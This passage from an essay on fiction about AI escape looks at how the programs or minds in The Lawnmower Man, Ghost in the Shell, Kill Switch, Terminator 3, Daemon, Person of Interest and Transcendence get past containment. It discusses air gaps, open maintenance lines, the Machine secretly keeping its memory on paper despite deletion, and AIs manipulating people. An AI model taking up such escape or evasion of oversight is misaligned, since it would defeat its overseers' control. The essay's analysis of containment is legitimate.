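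P-1 and Morris's worm spread by leaving copies behind, but ME, like Creeper, has to move from one machine to the next by starting a copy there and erasing the original. This is awkward for a first-person narrator, because there will be two of them if the erasure fails and none if the original is erased but the copy doesn't start.

ME also cannot deal with problems while it moves between computers, because it is not running then. A simpler program has to arrive first and prepare the new computer, as Morris's 99 lines of code did for his worm. The barrier in Thomas's novel is therefore partly the next machine, which must be able to run ME, and partly the firm that owns that machine.

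Pinocchio Inc.'s spy program has to enter unfamiliar computers, hide in them and make its own decisions, and these abilities also make it difficult to contain. Gregory gave P-1 similar abilities to get free computer time, but Pinocchio Inc. pays for them as features of a product. Algis Budrys, reviewing the novel for *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, thought the plot wandered and disliked its view of human nature, but he admired Thomas's account of how a program might become independent and learn to manipulate people.

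## The Lawnmower Man (1992) and the escape through a maintenance line

In *The Lawnmower Man*, which reached American cinemas in March 1992, the escaping mind is an uploaded human. Jobe Smith, a gardener, leaves his body for a laboratory's mainframe, then escapes through the one line that nobody remembered to close. He doesn't have to erase a copy of himself, as the program in *ME* does each time it moves to another computer.

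Brett Leonard directed the film and wrote it with his partner, Gimel Everett, who also produced it. The producers who first approached him owned the rights to a Stephen King short story and wanted a film about a man who grinds women into fertiliser. Leonard told Jones, in *The oral history of The Lawnmower Man*, that he instead suggested virtual reality, which surrounds a user with computer-generated scenery, usually through a headset. He had wanted to film it since Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers, put a headset on him. The producers did not know what virtual reality was, so he and Everett made a twenty-minute video to explain it.

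UploadVR's *Nearly 25 Years After 'The Lawnmower Man', Director Brett Leonard Sees VR* lists Leonard's sources as *Frankenstein*, William Gibson and *Flowers for Algernon*, Daniel Keyes's story of an operation that temporarily makes a man of low intelligence brilliant. Leonard thinks Jobe was the first character on film to become "a networked human being". He may be right about film, since the man sent into a mainframe in *Tron* (1982) returned to the outside world. On television, *Max Headroom* (1985) had already put a copy of a reporter's mind into a computer, though the reporter himself lived on outside it.

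### From the lawn to the mainframe

Dr Lawrence Angelo, a scientist at Virtual Space Industries (VSI), wants to raise intelligence with drugs and virtual reality. A secret agency called the Shop pays for the work because it wants better soldiers. After an experimental chimpanzee turns violent and dies, Angelo tries the treatment on Jobe, who mows his lawn and has an intellectual disability. Angelo leaves out the drugs that made the chimpanzee aggressive, but Timms, the project director, secretly puts them back. Jobe learns Latin in two hours, begins to read minds and move objects by thought, and kills people who had mistreated him.

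SF Encyclopedia's *Lawnmower Man, The* ridicules the suggestion that "computer-generated scenery makes you clever". Byrd had made much the same complaint about P-1's sudden command of English, and Leonard and Everett explain even less than Ryan did.

Jobe also wants a network for the people connected to it, whereas P-1 needed storage and the Mailman needed processing time. Justin (2023), in *The Lawnmower Man (1992)*, quotes Jobe's prediction that by 2001 everyone on the planet will be hooked into virtual reality, and therefore into him.

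### Closing the exits

Jobe tells Angelo that he plans to enter VSI's mainframe, reach all the world's computer systems from there, and announce his birth by making every telephone ring. He destroys the team that the Shop sends to capture him. He then disposes of the laboratory's guards and uses its equipment to leave his body.

Angelo encrypts the mainframe's connections to the outside world and sets bombs to destroy the building. In Movie Pooper's *The Lawnmower Man*, he prepares the bombs first, while other summaries reverse the order. He needs both measures because Jobe could escape if somebody reopened a connection, and the bombs would then be useless.

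Encryption is an odd way to confine Jobe to the mainframe, because it only prevents people without the key from reading data, and a computer can send encrypted data as easily as any other kind. It could confine him if the equipment at the far end rejected everything that wasn't encrypted with the right key. Jobe would then control the mainframe but lack the key he needed to get a message accepted. But if Angelo's program stored that key in the mainframe's memory, Jobe might have been able to read it. Unplugging the cables would have been safer, at least if Jobe lost his power to move objects when he left his body.

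The laboratory could have isolated its mainframe much earlier. VSI does secret military work and has already lost control of one subject, yet the mainframe still has outside lines when Jobe enters it. Gerrold's characters in *When HARLIE Was One* at least discuss doing without a telephone link. Nobody at VSI seems to have considered it, perhaps because they were guarding against the physical escape of a violent animal or a violent man.

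Jobe tries one exit after another and finds them closed. Angelo, who feels responsible for him, enters virtual reality to reason with him and is ready to die there if he fails. Jobe overpowers him and crucifies his virtual body. Jobe then notices that Peter, the ten-year-old boy who was his friend before the experiments, has entered the building. He frees Angelo so that Angelo can get Peter out, then resumes his search. Moments before the explosion, he finds a maintenance line that Angelo has missed.

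The maintenance line is the most believable detail in the film. In the 1980s, computer makers often diagnosed faults in their customers' machines over a separate telephone line with its own modem. Such a line might not appear on a list of network connections, and the people who used it worked for another company. DEC's VAX computers came with a FIELD account for visiting engineers, and many owners never changed its password, SERVICE. In 1988, Morris's worm used a similar leftover, the test mode in Sendmail.

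Angelo also has a much harder task than Jobe, because he has to close every line and Jobe needs only one. If the mainframe has a hundred outside lines and Angelo has a one per cent chance of overlooking each, the chance that he overlooks at least one is 63 per cent. He could have reduced that chance by working from a complete list prepared beforehand, but he is improvising in a building that is about to explode.

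The line is much less believable as a way out for a whole mind. A fast modem of about 1990 sent 9,600 bits a second. Mark Malmberg, whose studio Xaos made some of the film's animation, told Jones that the studio's entire system could store one gigabyte, which seemed huge at the time. If Jobe had fitted into that gigabyte, he would have needed nearly ten days to leave through such a modem. At one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, he would have needed about 2,600 years. Jimi Simmons, another of the effects artists, recalled that sending their own files electronically took days, so they fetched the tapes in person.

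### A mind that moves without copying

The film depicts the network as a place where Jobe has a body and the exits are doors. He can be at only one door at a time, and when he goes through the last one, he leaves the mainframe empty.

Unlike Jobe's escape, sending a file over the internet makes a copy. The sending computer divides the file into small packets, keeps a copy of each until the receiver confirms that it has arrived, and resends any that are missing. The original file stays on the sender's computer until somebody deletes it. If Jobe had left in this way, there would have been two of him, one on the telephone network and one still in the mainframe with the bombs. The explosion would then have erased the one in the mainframe, whereas ME has to erase the copy it leaves behind.

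To create the digital Jobe, the effects company Angel Studios drew a grid on the actor Jeff Fahey's face with eyeliner, photographed him from the front and side, and turned some thirty or forty expressions into computer models (Failes, 2017, *The Lawnmower Man at 25*). In The Companion's *Lawnmower Man*, Michael Limber of Angel Studios recalls visiting Fahey at home to do this.

The bombs and the suspense of the last act both depend on there being only one Jobe. If he could copy himself, he could have sent a copy out as soon as he entered the mainframe, or put one to work on every line at once, and destroying the building would have removed only one copy among many. That assumption was already old-fashioned in 1992, long after Benford's VIRUS and more than three years after the Morris worm.

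Vinge's Other Plane also looks like a landscape, but it only represents the computers behind it, and Pollack's body stays at home. Leonard and Everett took the landscape literally. Leonard told UploadVR that Jobe "literally becomes data", but in the film Jobe speaks of becoming pure energy. That fits what he does on screen much better, because energy that flows out of a battery is no longer in it. In *Hanging on the Telephone*, Martin (1994) calls the film a fantasy about energy of every kind and compares it to an older world of spirits that come and go.

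The spirits probably come partly from Everett. Leonard told Harris, in *HDTGM*, that she was a very spiritual person who taught him to see that side of virtual reality. When a soul leaves the body, nobody expects it to leave a duplicate behind. Jobe makes that kind of journey twice, first from his brain to the mainframe and then from the mainframe to the world. The film never addresses whether the first journey killed him and left a copy that believed it was Jobe. Vinge had at least tried to make Erythrina's change gradual.

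### Every telephone on the planet

Some time after the explosion, Angelo is at home with Peter and Peter's mother when the telephone rings. Another rings, then telephones all over the world, as in Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein". Jobe had promised that his birth cry would be "the sound of every phone on this planet ringing in unison" (quoted in Movie Mistakes' *The Lawnmower Man*).

A computer network would have meant little to most of the audience. In 1992 the internet connected about a million computers, mostly in universities, companies and government offices, while the world had more than 500 million telephone lines. Nearly everyone in an American cinema had a telephone at home and knew that it could reach other countries. Telephones also ring, so Leonard could show Jobe's arrival without a computer screen.

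Martin adds two reasons from the history of film. In thrillers, a ringing telephone often means that an attacker has got into the house, because anyone who owns a telephone can be reached through it. Film-makers also noticed early that a telephone call, like a cut, instantly joins distant places. The ending of *The Lawnmower Man* uses both effects, cutting from one ringing telephone to the next until the intrusion is worldwide.

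The idea of virtual reality that Leonard had picked up from Lanier also included telephones. *Right Before My Eyes*, an article about Lanier's equipment, describes two people meeting in a triangular virtual room with the logo of PacBell, the Californian telephone company, hovering in one corner. Jobe expects virtual reality to spread everywhere, just as the telegraph grew into the telephone and radio into television.

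By 1992 the telephone network was also a network of computers, and Americans had recently seen a fault spread through it. In January 1990 one of AT&T's exchanges in New York restarted after a minor failure, and the messages it sent when it came back made other exchanges restart in turn. For nine hours about half of the company's long-distance calls failed. A software bug caused the outage, with no intruder involved, but the episode made it a little easier to believe that one mind could disturb every exchange at once.

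The ringing doesn't show whether Jobe has spread into every exchange or is sending them orders from one computer, as Leinster's Joe did from a family's living room. He also couldn't have rung every telephone at once, because exchanges usually had only enough power to ring some of their lines at a time.

The film ends without showing what Jobe does next. Leonard told Bye, in *Building Storyworlds with Lawnmower Man's Brett Leonard*, that a cautionary tale should show both the dark and the light without giving the answer. The ending leans toward the dark, however, because Jobe has just killed several people and announced that humanity needs him to lead it.

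### The first audiences

Some of the film's first reviews appeared on Usenet, a worldwide network. Leeper (1992) posted his, *Lawnmower Man*, from AT&T, and others followed from Xerox and from universities in New Hampshire and Queensland. Leeper found the plot predictable and the graphics spectacular. Sarah Elkins of Xerox enjoyed the film but found little original in it apart from virtual reality. Murray Chapman, in Queensland, thought it had ten minutes of stunning graphics and ninety of B-movie. None of the four reviewers mentions how Jobe gets out of the mainframe or whether he could, although they all used computer networks and the Morris worm was less than four years old. Chapman refers only to a "predictable apocalyptic ending".

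Newton (1992), in *Horror review*, complained that the film took little more than its name from King's story. King successfully sued to stop the distributor from using his name to sell it. The film still earned about $32 million in the United States and Canada, and many viewers remembered it for the animation. Malmberg told Failes that the animation was largely responsible for any success the film had.

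### Jobe in the sequel

*Lawnmower Man 2: Beyond Cyberspace* (1996), which Farhad Mann wrote and directed, undoes most of the escape. Jobe physically survived the explosion, and a company uses his mind in a plan to move its computers into cyberspace. According to Moria Reviews, he is looking for an encryption sequence that will open every program in the world and let him bring down society. He expects the survivors to take refuge in a virtual city where he will be their messiah.

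In the first film, one open line was enough for Jobe to reach computers around the world. In the sequel, every system is protected, which is closer to real networks, where getting into one computer does not automatically open the others. But Mann then introduces a single key that opens every system. Real systems used many kinds of encryption and a great many separate keys. Even the Clipper chip, which the American government proposed in 1993 so that it could listen to encrypted telephone calls, would have had a different key in each device.

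Moria Reviews compares moving a computer network into cyberspace to moving a film projector into the picture on the screen, and points out that crashing the world's computers would presumably switch off cyberspace too. The first film treats the network as a place inside a machine, which is why Angelo uses bombs, but the sequel largely ignores the machine. The Los Angeles Times' *Virtual Reality Gets Lost in Cyberspace in 'Man 2'* complains that it is very hard to tell when the characters are in virtual reality.

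### A man among the programs

Jobe fits awkwardly among these characters because nobody programmed him. P-1's conduct stems from two instructions from Gregory, and the Mailman's from a request by the NSA. Jobe's stems from years of ill-treatment and from drugs that Timms gave him without Angelo's knowledge. More careful programming would not have prevented it, though leaving him alone might have. Elkins noticed that Angelo is "not too interested in 'informed consent'", and a 2024 review by Anton Bitel, quoted in Rotten Tomatoes' *The Lawnmower Man*, calls Jobe a victim as well as the villain.

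Jobe's human origins hardly change how he could be contained, since once he is in the mainframe he needs a line out and a computer at the other end that can run him, just as P-1 did. But they matter a great deal to what Angelo is entitled to do. Pollack and Erythrina could erase every copy of DON.MAC without hesitation because it was only a simulator, but if Jobe is still a person, blowing up the mainframe kills him. Angelo never settles whether he is. He tells Jobe, "you're not even human any more", then risks his own life to talk to him. Will Caster's wife faces a harder version of this choice in *Transcendence*.

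Mann's sequel avoids the choice by giving Jobe his body back. Movie Mistakes' *Lawnmower Man 2* describes an ending in which the heroes destroy his virtual world and find him in a laboratory, his powers gone and his mind as it was before the experiments. Peter promises to look after him.

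## Stories written for the public internet, 1995 to 2013

When *The Lawnmower Man* ended with ringing telephones, few moviegoers had used a computer network. Ten years later, about half of American households had internet access. Writers no longer had to explain how a program could reach the rest of the world, but they now needed a reason for a computer in a story to be offline.

In *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*, Lottor (1992) counted the internet's hosts, meaning computers with their own name and network address, by collecting the lists that each part of the network kept. The survey continued for decades.

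| Date | Hosts | Story from about that time |
|---|---|---|
| August 1981 | 213 | *True Names* |
| October 1984 | 1,024 | *Neuromancer* |
| January 1992 | 727,000 | *The Lawnmower Man* |
| January 1996 | 9.5 million | *Ghost in the Shell* |
| January 1998 | 30 million | "Kill Switch" |
| January 2003 | 172 million | *Terminator 3* |
| July 2005 | 353 million | *Daemon* |
| January 2014 | 996 million | *Person of Interest* |

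The number of hosts doubled about every eighteen months on average for 32 years, but the counts are rough. The 1996 figure comes from Gray's *Internet Growth Summary* (1996), which adds that only 1.7 million of those 9.5 million hosts answered when contacted. The rest were switched off, sat behind firewalls (barriers that block unwanted traffic) or existed only on a list, so a program looking for new hosts would have got no reply from about four in five. ISC's *About the Internet Domain Survey* says the surveyors changed their method because so many organisations had begun to hide their lists by 1997, so earlier and later counts are not strictly comparable. CircleID's *Addressing 2013* (2014), the source of the last figure, also gives a lower estimate of 705 million from the equipment maker Cisco and puts the number of people online at 2.76 billion.

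### Homes, search engines and rented computers

Home internet access gave an escaping program computers to occupy that no administrator looked after. ITU (2010), a report from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, estimated that two billion people would be online by the end of that year, almost 1.6 billion of them with access at home. ITU later estimated that 18 per cent of the world's households had a connection in 2005 and 46 per cent in 2015. P-1 had to deceive professional operators who read reports of computer use, while home users were more likely to attribute a slowdown to the computer's age.

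A household with a modem dialed its internet provider, stayed online for an hour or so and disconnected. A program spread across such computers would have lost contact with most of them every night. Broadband stayed connected, and by 2013, according to CircleID, it had saturated the market in many richer countries.

Search engines let a program learn more without breaking into other computers. P-1 read books and newspapers in publishers' computers it had captured, whereas a program in 2000 could have read much of the public web by requesting pages. It could also have looked up who worked where and who might need money, which would have been useful if it needed human help.

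In 2006 Amazon began to rent out computers for ten cents an hour. At that price, renting as many machines as P-1 captured would have cost about $2,000 an hour. A program with money did not need to break in, and the owner of the machines had no reason to remove a paying customer. Amazon took 4.6 million new IP addresses in 2013, more than anyone except a Brazilian telephone company. Rented computers were also hard to locate. CircleID found another million addresses registered to a cloud company in the Seychelles, a country of about 90,000 people, and warned that such records reveal little about where the machines are.

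Writers now had to explain why a computer was not connected to a network. In the television miniseries *Battlestar Galactica* (2003), an attack disables the rest of the fleet, but an old warship that is about to become a museum survives because its commander has never let anyone network its computers.

### A fugitive in a body: *Ghost in the Shell*

Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), based on a manga by Masamune Shirow, takes place in 2029, when people connect their brains directly to networks. A hacker known as the Puppet Master breaks into those brains. One victim, a dustman who has lived alone for ten years, has false memories of a wife and daughter. He runs a program that a sympathetic stranger gave him, using a different telephone at each stop on his round. He is helping to attack the mind of the foreign minister's interpreter, but he thinks he is spying on the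 mind of his estranged wife.

Then a factory for artificial bodies assembles one that nobody ordered. It walks out and a lorry runs it over. The police find signs of a mind in it, although it contains no human brain cells. Nakamura, who runs a secret branch of the foreign ministry called Section 6, tells them that his team lured the Puppet Master into this body and killed its original one. The Puppet Master wakes up and corrects him, saying it never had another body. In the dialogue reproduced in Scraps from the Loft's *Ghost in the Shell (1995)*, it denies being an artificial intelligence, calls itself a living being "created in the sea of information" and requests political asylum.

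This account of its origin is true of its awareness but not of the program itself. The police learn that Section 6 started Project 2501, the program's code name, a year before anybody had heard of the Puppet Master. Its programmers built it for industrial espionage and political manipulation, and it later says that it became aware of itself while travelling through the networks on that work. P-1 developed in much the same way. Clarke's telephone system differs from both because it was designed only to connect calls.

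Most of the earlier programs try to escape from a machine into the network, but the Puppet Master in Mamoru Oshii's *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) has been in the network for years and ends up in a machine. It says that Section 6's "reactive barriers" were too strong for it, and also that its programmers, who regarded its awareness as a fault, meant to isolate it in a body. Both can be true if Section 6 closed every route except the one into the factory that built the body. A body is a good place to confine a program because it has one power supply and can be shot. Oshii doesn't explain how the barriers work, or why a program that had roamed the world's networks could not have left a copy outside them.

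Major Kusanagi, the police officer who connects her mind to Oshii's program, asks it about copies. It answers that "a copy is just an identical image", so a single virus could destroy them all. Living things avoid this by having offspring that differ from them and then dying. The program therefore asks to merge with her and have varied descendants on the net. Eichin and Rochlis had made a similar argument about the Morris worm, comparing the
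variety among computers, which limited the worm, to genetic diversity in animals. Oshii's program applies the same reasoning to itself.

The argument is good against exact copies but weaker against copying in general, because by the early 1990s virus writers were already producing viruses that altered their own code with each copy, so that no single pattern would detect them all. Project 2501 could presumably have done better. Even identical copies on a hundred computers would have been much safer than one body in a building surrounded by snipers. Reproduction in Project 2501's sense makes it more like a living thing, as it wants, but is a poor way to escape immediate danger.

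The merger succeeds even though Section 6 sends snipers to destroy both the program and Kusanagi. The snipers destroy the program's body, but Kusanagi's colleague Batou shields her head with his arm. She wakes in a child's artificial body as a combination of the two minds and leaves to explore the net.

### A trailer with a fast line: "Kill Switch"

William Gibson was vague about where the merged intelligence in *Neuromancer* was located. He and the novelist Tom Maddox were more specific in "Kill Switch", an episode of *The X-Files* broadcast in February 1998, which places its AI program in a rusty trailer on a derelict chicken farm in Virginia.

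Donald Gelman, a software pioneer, had released a linked set of viruses onto the internet fifteen years earlier to evolve there. That would have been in 1983, when Lottor counted 562 hosts. By the date of the broadcast there were about fifty thousand times as many. Gelman and two younger colleagues, Esther Nairn and David Markham, looked after the program, which Esther calls "wildlife loose on the net", until it began to show intentions of its own and stopped answering them.

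Gelman writes a program called Kill Switch to immobilise the artificial intelligence and tries to send it over the internet from a diner. The artificial intelligence telephones several drug dealers and tells each that an enemy or a thief is at the diner. It then calls two federal marshals about an escaped prisoner, and Gelman dies in the shooting. As with Burke's death in *The Adolescence of P-1*, people kill because they believe what a computer has told them. The artificial intelligence can also fire a military satellite's energy weapon, so it does not need the dealers, and Esther attributes its use of them to its sense of humour.

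She believes the transmission failed because it took too long and gave the program time to react. Modem speeds of the time support this explanation. If Kill Switch filled its compact disc, about 650 megabytes, a good home modem of 1998 would have needed more than a day to send it. The disc also holds a song by the Platters, so Kill Switch may have been smaller, but even a tenth of that size would have taken over two and a half hours.

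Esther also explains that until the program learns to disguise itself completely, it cannot hide on the network indefinitely, so it has built "a physical nexus of hardware" as a home. To stay connected to the rest of the network, it needs at least a T3, a leased line that carried 45 million bits a second, as much as eight hundred modems. In 1998 such lines went to research laboratories and internet companies. The detective Fox Mulder gets a map of them, climbs a telephone pole and follows the cable to the farm. A company in Palo Alto that appears in no other records pays the bill.

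This was a sound way to look for a large program in 1998, because a distributed mind has to move a lot of data between its parts, and somebody has to install the line and charge for it. It would no longer have worked by 2013, when American cable companies were selling connections of that speed to households.

According to the script at The X Files Transcripts Archive, the trailer reads Mulder's thumbprint from the doorbell and retrieves his personnel file. Once he is inside, the AI straps him into a harness and shows him a false hospital where nurses ask for Kill Switch. It wants the disc that holds the program, to study it and make itself immune. When Esther and Mulder's partner Dana Scully arrive, the AI opens its disc drive and gives Mulder electric shocks until Scully puts the disc in.

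The restraints open and the satellite stops aiming, but Esther starts it again from the keyboard. She and Markham had planned to upload themselves into the program and live there together, and he is already dead in the other harness. She straps herself in, and the satellite destroys the trailer. Tor.com's column *Reopening The X-Files* (2012) found this either clever or completely baffling, since Esther seems to destroy the program she is joining. The best explanation is that the trailer held only part of the program. Afterwards an insult Esther had used appears on the computer screen of one of Mulder's friends, and the last scene shows a second trailer, in Nebraska, where a camera follows a boy who has climbed the fence to get his football.

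If there are two trailers, there may be many more. Someone would have to find and enter each one to load Kill Switch by hand, and the AI has now had a chance to read the disc.

### No core to destroy: *Terminator 3*

In the first two *Terminator* films, Skynet is a military computer that will start a nuclear war. The heroes of *Terminator 2* (1991) try to prevent the war by destroying the laboratory and chips that would have led to Skynet. In Jonathan Mostow's *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the war can no longer be prevented this way.

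In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the US Air Force has developed Skynet but keeps it disconnected from the weapons. An unidentified virus is disrupting the civilian internet and spreading into military systems. General Brewster, who runs the project, doesn't trust Skynet to act without human control, but his superiors press him to connect it to everything so that it can find and remove the virus. He gives the order, the firewalls come down, and Skynet takes command of the armed forces. The virus was part of Skynet. The plot resembles that of "The Scarred Man", in which Sapiro sells the cure for an infection he started, except that here the supposed cure is the infection itself.

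The plot had a real parallel that year. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. It did nothing but copy itself, yet it interfered with cash machines and an emergency call centre near Seattle. Mostow doesn't explain how any part of Skynet reached the internet. By the time Brewster makes his decision, the program has already escaped, and he controls only whether it gets the missiles.

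John Connor, who is supposed to lead the human resistance, and Brewster's daughter Kate take explosives to Crystal Peak, a mountain bunker where they expect to find Skynet's central computer. Instead they find a fallout shelter for officials, with equipment several decades old. Brewster sent them there so that they would survive. "There was no system core," Connor tells the audience. "It could not be shut down." He has realised that Skynet is software running on millions of ordinary machines in offices and student rooms.

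Ordinary computers had enough combined power to run Skynet as the film describes it. A technician says that Skynet runs at sixty teraflops, or sixty trillion calculations a second. A good desktop computer of 2003 managed a few billion, so about 20,000 of them could have matched it. SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search radio recordings for signals from other civilisations, already averaged nearly half of Skynet's speed in 2002. But each volunteer's computer worked on its own piece of the recording for hours and rarely needed to communicate. The parts of a mind would probably have to exchange data constantly, and home connections were slow at sending it. P-1 wanted to gather itself into a single machine for this reason.

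It is harder to explain why Skynet then fires nuclear missiles at the cities. Most of the offices and student rooms whose computers it runs on are there, along with the power stations and telephone exchanges that keep those computers running and connected, so the attack destroys the system Skynet depends on. Skynet might have moved to protected military computers first, but then it would again have a core that Connor could attack with his explosives.

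### Triggers, money and hired people: *Daemon*

Daniel Suarez, a software consultant, self-published *Daemon* in 2006, and a large publisher later republished it. In computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background and waits for some event. In the novel, Matthew Sobol, a designer of online games who is dying of brain cancer, writes a daemon that monitors news reports and activates when his obituary appears.

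The program in Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* consists of pieces on many computers that check for particular events and respond as its dead creator, Matthew Sobol, decided in advance. It has no awareness and makes no plans. It first kills two programmers who unknowingly helped Sobol build it, then takes over the computer systems of hundreds of companies and spends their money on recruiting people and building driverless vehicles, some of which are weapons.

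Suarez therefore doesn't have to explain how a program came to understand the world, a difficulty that Byrd found in P-1 and that Oshii's film passes over. The Daemon hires people for work that requires understanding. It finds Brian Gragg, a young criminal, through a hidden level in one of Sobol's games that only an unusually resourceful player could finish. It gets Charles Mosely out of prison and later has his missing son looked after. It gives Anji Anderson, a reporter who has just lost her job, stories that help her career and its own propaganda. On the telephone it uses a synthetic voice and asks yes-or-no questions, which were about the limit of speech recognition in 2006.

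Wintermute also hired people, but it judged them and changed its plans when they surprised it. Sobol's program only has to test candidates and pay the ones who pass. These recruits also have reasons to protect the program, since their new lives depend on it.

The authorities first treat the case as an ordinary crime, but they cannot question Sobol or offer him a deal. They raid his estate, where automatic defences kill most of the team, and the house is only a diversion. Removing the program from the companies is just as hard, because it will ruin any company that tries. Haflinger's worm in *The Shockwave Rider* relied on a similar threat. The government partly gives in, blaming the whole affair on Peter Sebeck, a police detective whom the Daemon has framed. Officials know he is innocent but have him sentenced to death so that the Daemon will not punish the infected companies. The Daemon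 fakes his execution and puts him to work.

Because the Daemon has no mind of its own, Suarez has to make its programmer, Sobol, extraordinary. Each trigger can respond only to something Sobol foresaw, so he must have foreseen nearly everything for the Daemon to stay ahead of the police and the National Security Agency. One investigator, the hacker Jon Ross, concludes that it anticipates their every move. Such foresight becomes less believable the longer the story continues after Sobol's death.

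The sequel, *Freedom™* (2010), partly solves the problem by giving more of the decisions to people. The Daemon's followers have a private network with ranks and tasks borrowed from online games, and they rate one another. When Gragg, now one of the most powerful of them, goes on a killing spree, bad ratings from the others reduce him from level 56 to level 10, without anyone having to predict his crimes. This also makes the Daemon more like a political movement with its own computer system, and the main question is no longer how to switch it off. A group of corporations and soldiers tries to seize it through a weakness in the code, but the weakness is a decoy that Sobol left for such people. Sebeck finally decides that the Daemon is not a threat, and it remains in place.

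### A memory on paper: *Person of Interest*

Jonathan Nolan created the television series *Person of Interest*, which ran on the American network CBS from 2011 to 2016. Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, has built the Machine, a system that monitors cameras, calls and messages for the US government to predict terrorist attacks. He has limited it more carefully than anyone in these stories since the builders of Wintermute.

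The government cannot look inside the Machine or ask it questions. It receives only the social security number of a person who is about to be involved in violence, as victim or attacker, and has to investigate for itself. Finch set this rule mainly to stop officials from using the Machine to spy on anyone they liked. The rule also limits the risk Vinge warned of, that a confined intelligence would talk its way out by giving helpful advice. A nine-digit number carries at most thirty bits of information, too few for a subtle argument, though the Machine can still influence people by choosing which numbers to send.

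Finch also makes the Machine delete its memories every midnight so that it cannot develop into a person with long-term aims. It keeps the ability to do its work but has to rebuild everything else. The earlier stories have nothing quite like this. Creeper and *ME*'s narrator erased themselves from each computer they left, but they took their memories with them.

In "Zero Day", a May 2013 episode of *Person of Interest*, Finch learns how the Machine has kept its memory despite his nightly deletion. It has invented a businessman, Ernest Thornhill, and set up a company in his name. Each day the Machine prints its memory before midnight as pages of seemingly meaningless code, and the company's clerks type it back in afterwards. In *True Names*, investigators found the Mailman's tampering because it could not alter paper records. Paper is useful to the Machine for a related reason, since Finch's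 deletion does not erase what is printed on it.

The method is slow. A typist who enters 300 characters a minute for eight hours gets through 144,000, so a hundred typists could restore about 14 megabytes a day, roughly the size of a few photographs. That is too little for even a minute of footage from a city's cameras, but it might preserve a summary of what the Machine had concluded and whom it cared about, which Finch was trying to prevent it from keeping. The clerks don't know what the work is for, and to them it seems an ordinary dull job.

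A week later, in "God Mode", Finch reaches the government site in Washington State where the Machine's computers are supposed to be and finds the hall empty. The Machine has arranged its own removal, and not even Finch knows where it has gone. It escaped from a guarded government building, unlike Vinge's forgotten kernel, which got away because nobody checked.

In "YHWH", a 2015 episode of *Person of Interest*, the Machine is hiding from Samaritan, a second artificial intelligence that has taken its place with the government and is hunting it. The Machine has spread across the national electricity grid, in the small control boxes that power companies attach to their lines. The hiding place is clever because there are a great many boxes, hardly anybody looks at them, and people will not switch off the grid to clear them. But even a very large number of these boxes would make a poor computer,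 because controllers of this kind do simple jobs with little memory and slow connections.

Samaritan disrupts the electricity supply region by region, which a human government would not do, until the Machine has almost nowhere left to run. Finch and his friends save it by compressing its essential code, once spread across a continent, onto memory chips in a single briefcase that could easily be lost. They later rebuild it, with difficulty and with gaps in its memory, on a cluster of games consoles.

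Finch eventually defeats Samaritan with a virus so destructive that it also threatens the Machine and much of the internet. Pollack and Erythrina did similar damage when they fought DON.MAC, but Finch knows beforehand what damage his virus will do and hesitates for a long time. In the final episode, a last copy of Samaritan escapes to a satellite. A copy of the Machine follows, destroys it, and returns to Earth.

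### From exits to removal

In *The Lawnmower Man*, Angelo has to close every line out of one building before Jobe finds an open one. In the later *Terminator 3* and *Daemon*, the program is already outside when the characters learn about it, so they have to find every copy or take away something that all the copies need, such as electricity, a fast line or the cooperation of paid helpers. People usually need these things too. The technicians in Leinster's 1946 story faced the same difficulty with a single building, but the characters in the later stories don't even know which buildings to turn off.

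A real worm soon showed that a program did not have to be clever to be this persistent. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Specialists analyzed its code, and companies in many countries worked together to block the internet addresses from which it was supposed to receive instructions, but Microsoft still found it on 1.7 million computers at the end of 2011. Somebody had to run Microsoft's free removal program on each computer, and many owners did not know that theirs were infected.

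## Transcendence (2014) and the mind connected to the internet

In *Transcendence*, the wife of a dying scientist uploads his mind to a computer. The upload asks to go online, and she trusts it and connects it to the internet, whereas Jobe in *The Lawnmower Man* had to search VSI's mainframe for a line that Angelo had missed. Wally Pfister directed *Transcendence* from a screenplay by Jack Paglen, and Warner Bros. released it in American cinemas on 18 April 2014.

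### Evelyn makes the connection

Will Caster and his wife, Evelyn, are AI researchers in Berkeley, California, who have built PINN (Physically Independent Neural Network), a nearly self-aware machine that runs on quantum processors. A terrorist group called Revolutionary Independence From Technology (RIFT) attacks AI laboratories across the United States in a single day. One member shoots Will with a bullet containing polonium, a radioactive metal, and doctors give him about a month to live.

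Prisco (2014) writes in *"Transcendence" A Movie Review* that one of the murdered researchers had recently uploaded a monkey. Evelyn decides to upload Will too. She steals PINN's processors from the closed laboratory and sets them up in an abandoned warehouse, where Max Waters, a neurobiologist and the couple's best friend, helps her. Will dies, and at first they think the upload has failed. As they switch off the screens, a line of text appears, asking whether anyone is there.

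The upload immediately starts rewriting its own code. According to High On Films, it asks for a processor three times as capable, then for an internet connection to reach financial markets and educational databases. Max cuts it off. TV Tropes' *Transcendence* points out that the Will Max knew was never so forward, and Max suspects they are talking to PINN with some of Will's memories. Evelyn is offended and tells him to leave.

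Up to this point an air gap confines the upload, and nothing suggests that it could cross the gap alone. The safeguard depends on Max and Evelyn, either of whom could connect a cable or an aerial. Armed forces often require two officers to act together to launch a nuclear missile, so that one person's bad judgement is not enough to cause a launch. Max and Evelyn have no such rule, and Evelyn has just sent away Max, who objects.

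RIFT kidnaps Max outside a bar and uses his phone to find the warehouse. With the attackers on their way, Evelyn connects the upload to the internet through a satellite link and escapes before they wreck the equipment. Baum (2014), in *Film Review*, blames the raid for hurrying her. She could have waited and tested the upload until then, but once RIFT was coming, keeping it offline meant losing Will for certain.

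A student reviewer in The Daily Free Press compared Evelyn's decision to "giving HAL your Wi-Fi password", referring to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But Evelyn believes she is talking to her husband and doesn't see herself as a guard, so the upload doesn't need the cunning of Vinge's imprisoned machine or Yudkowsky's powers of persuasion. A program only imitating Will could have made the same request and received the same answer.

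### Thirty-two seconds

Pfister's scientific advisers included Jose Carmena, a neuroscientist, and Michel Maharbiz, an electrical engineer, both at the University of California, Berkeley. In Sloan Science and Film's interview with them, also titled *Transcendence*, Maharbiz says he was amused that the whole machine seems to reach the satellite in thirty-two seconds, when he could not download a YouTube clip in that time.

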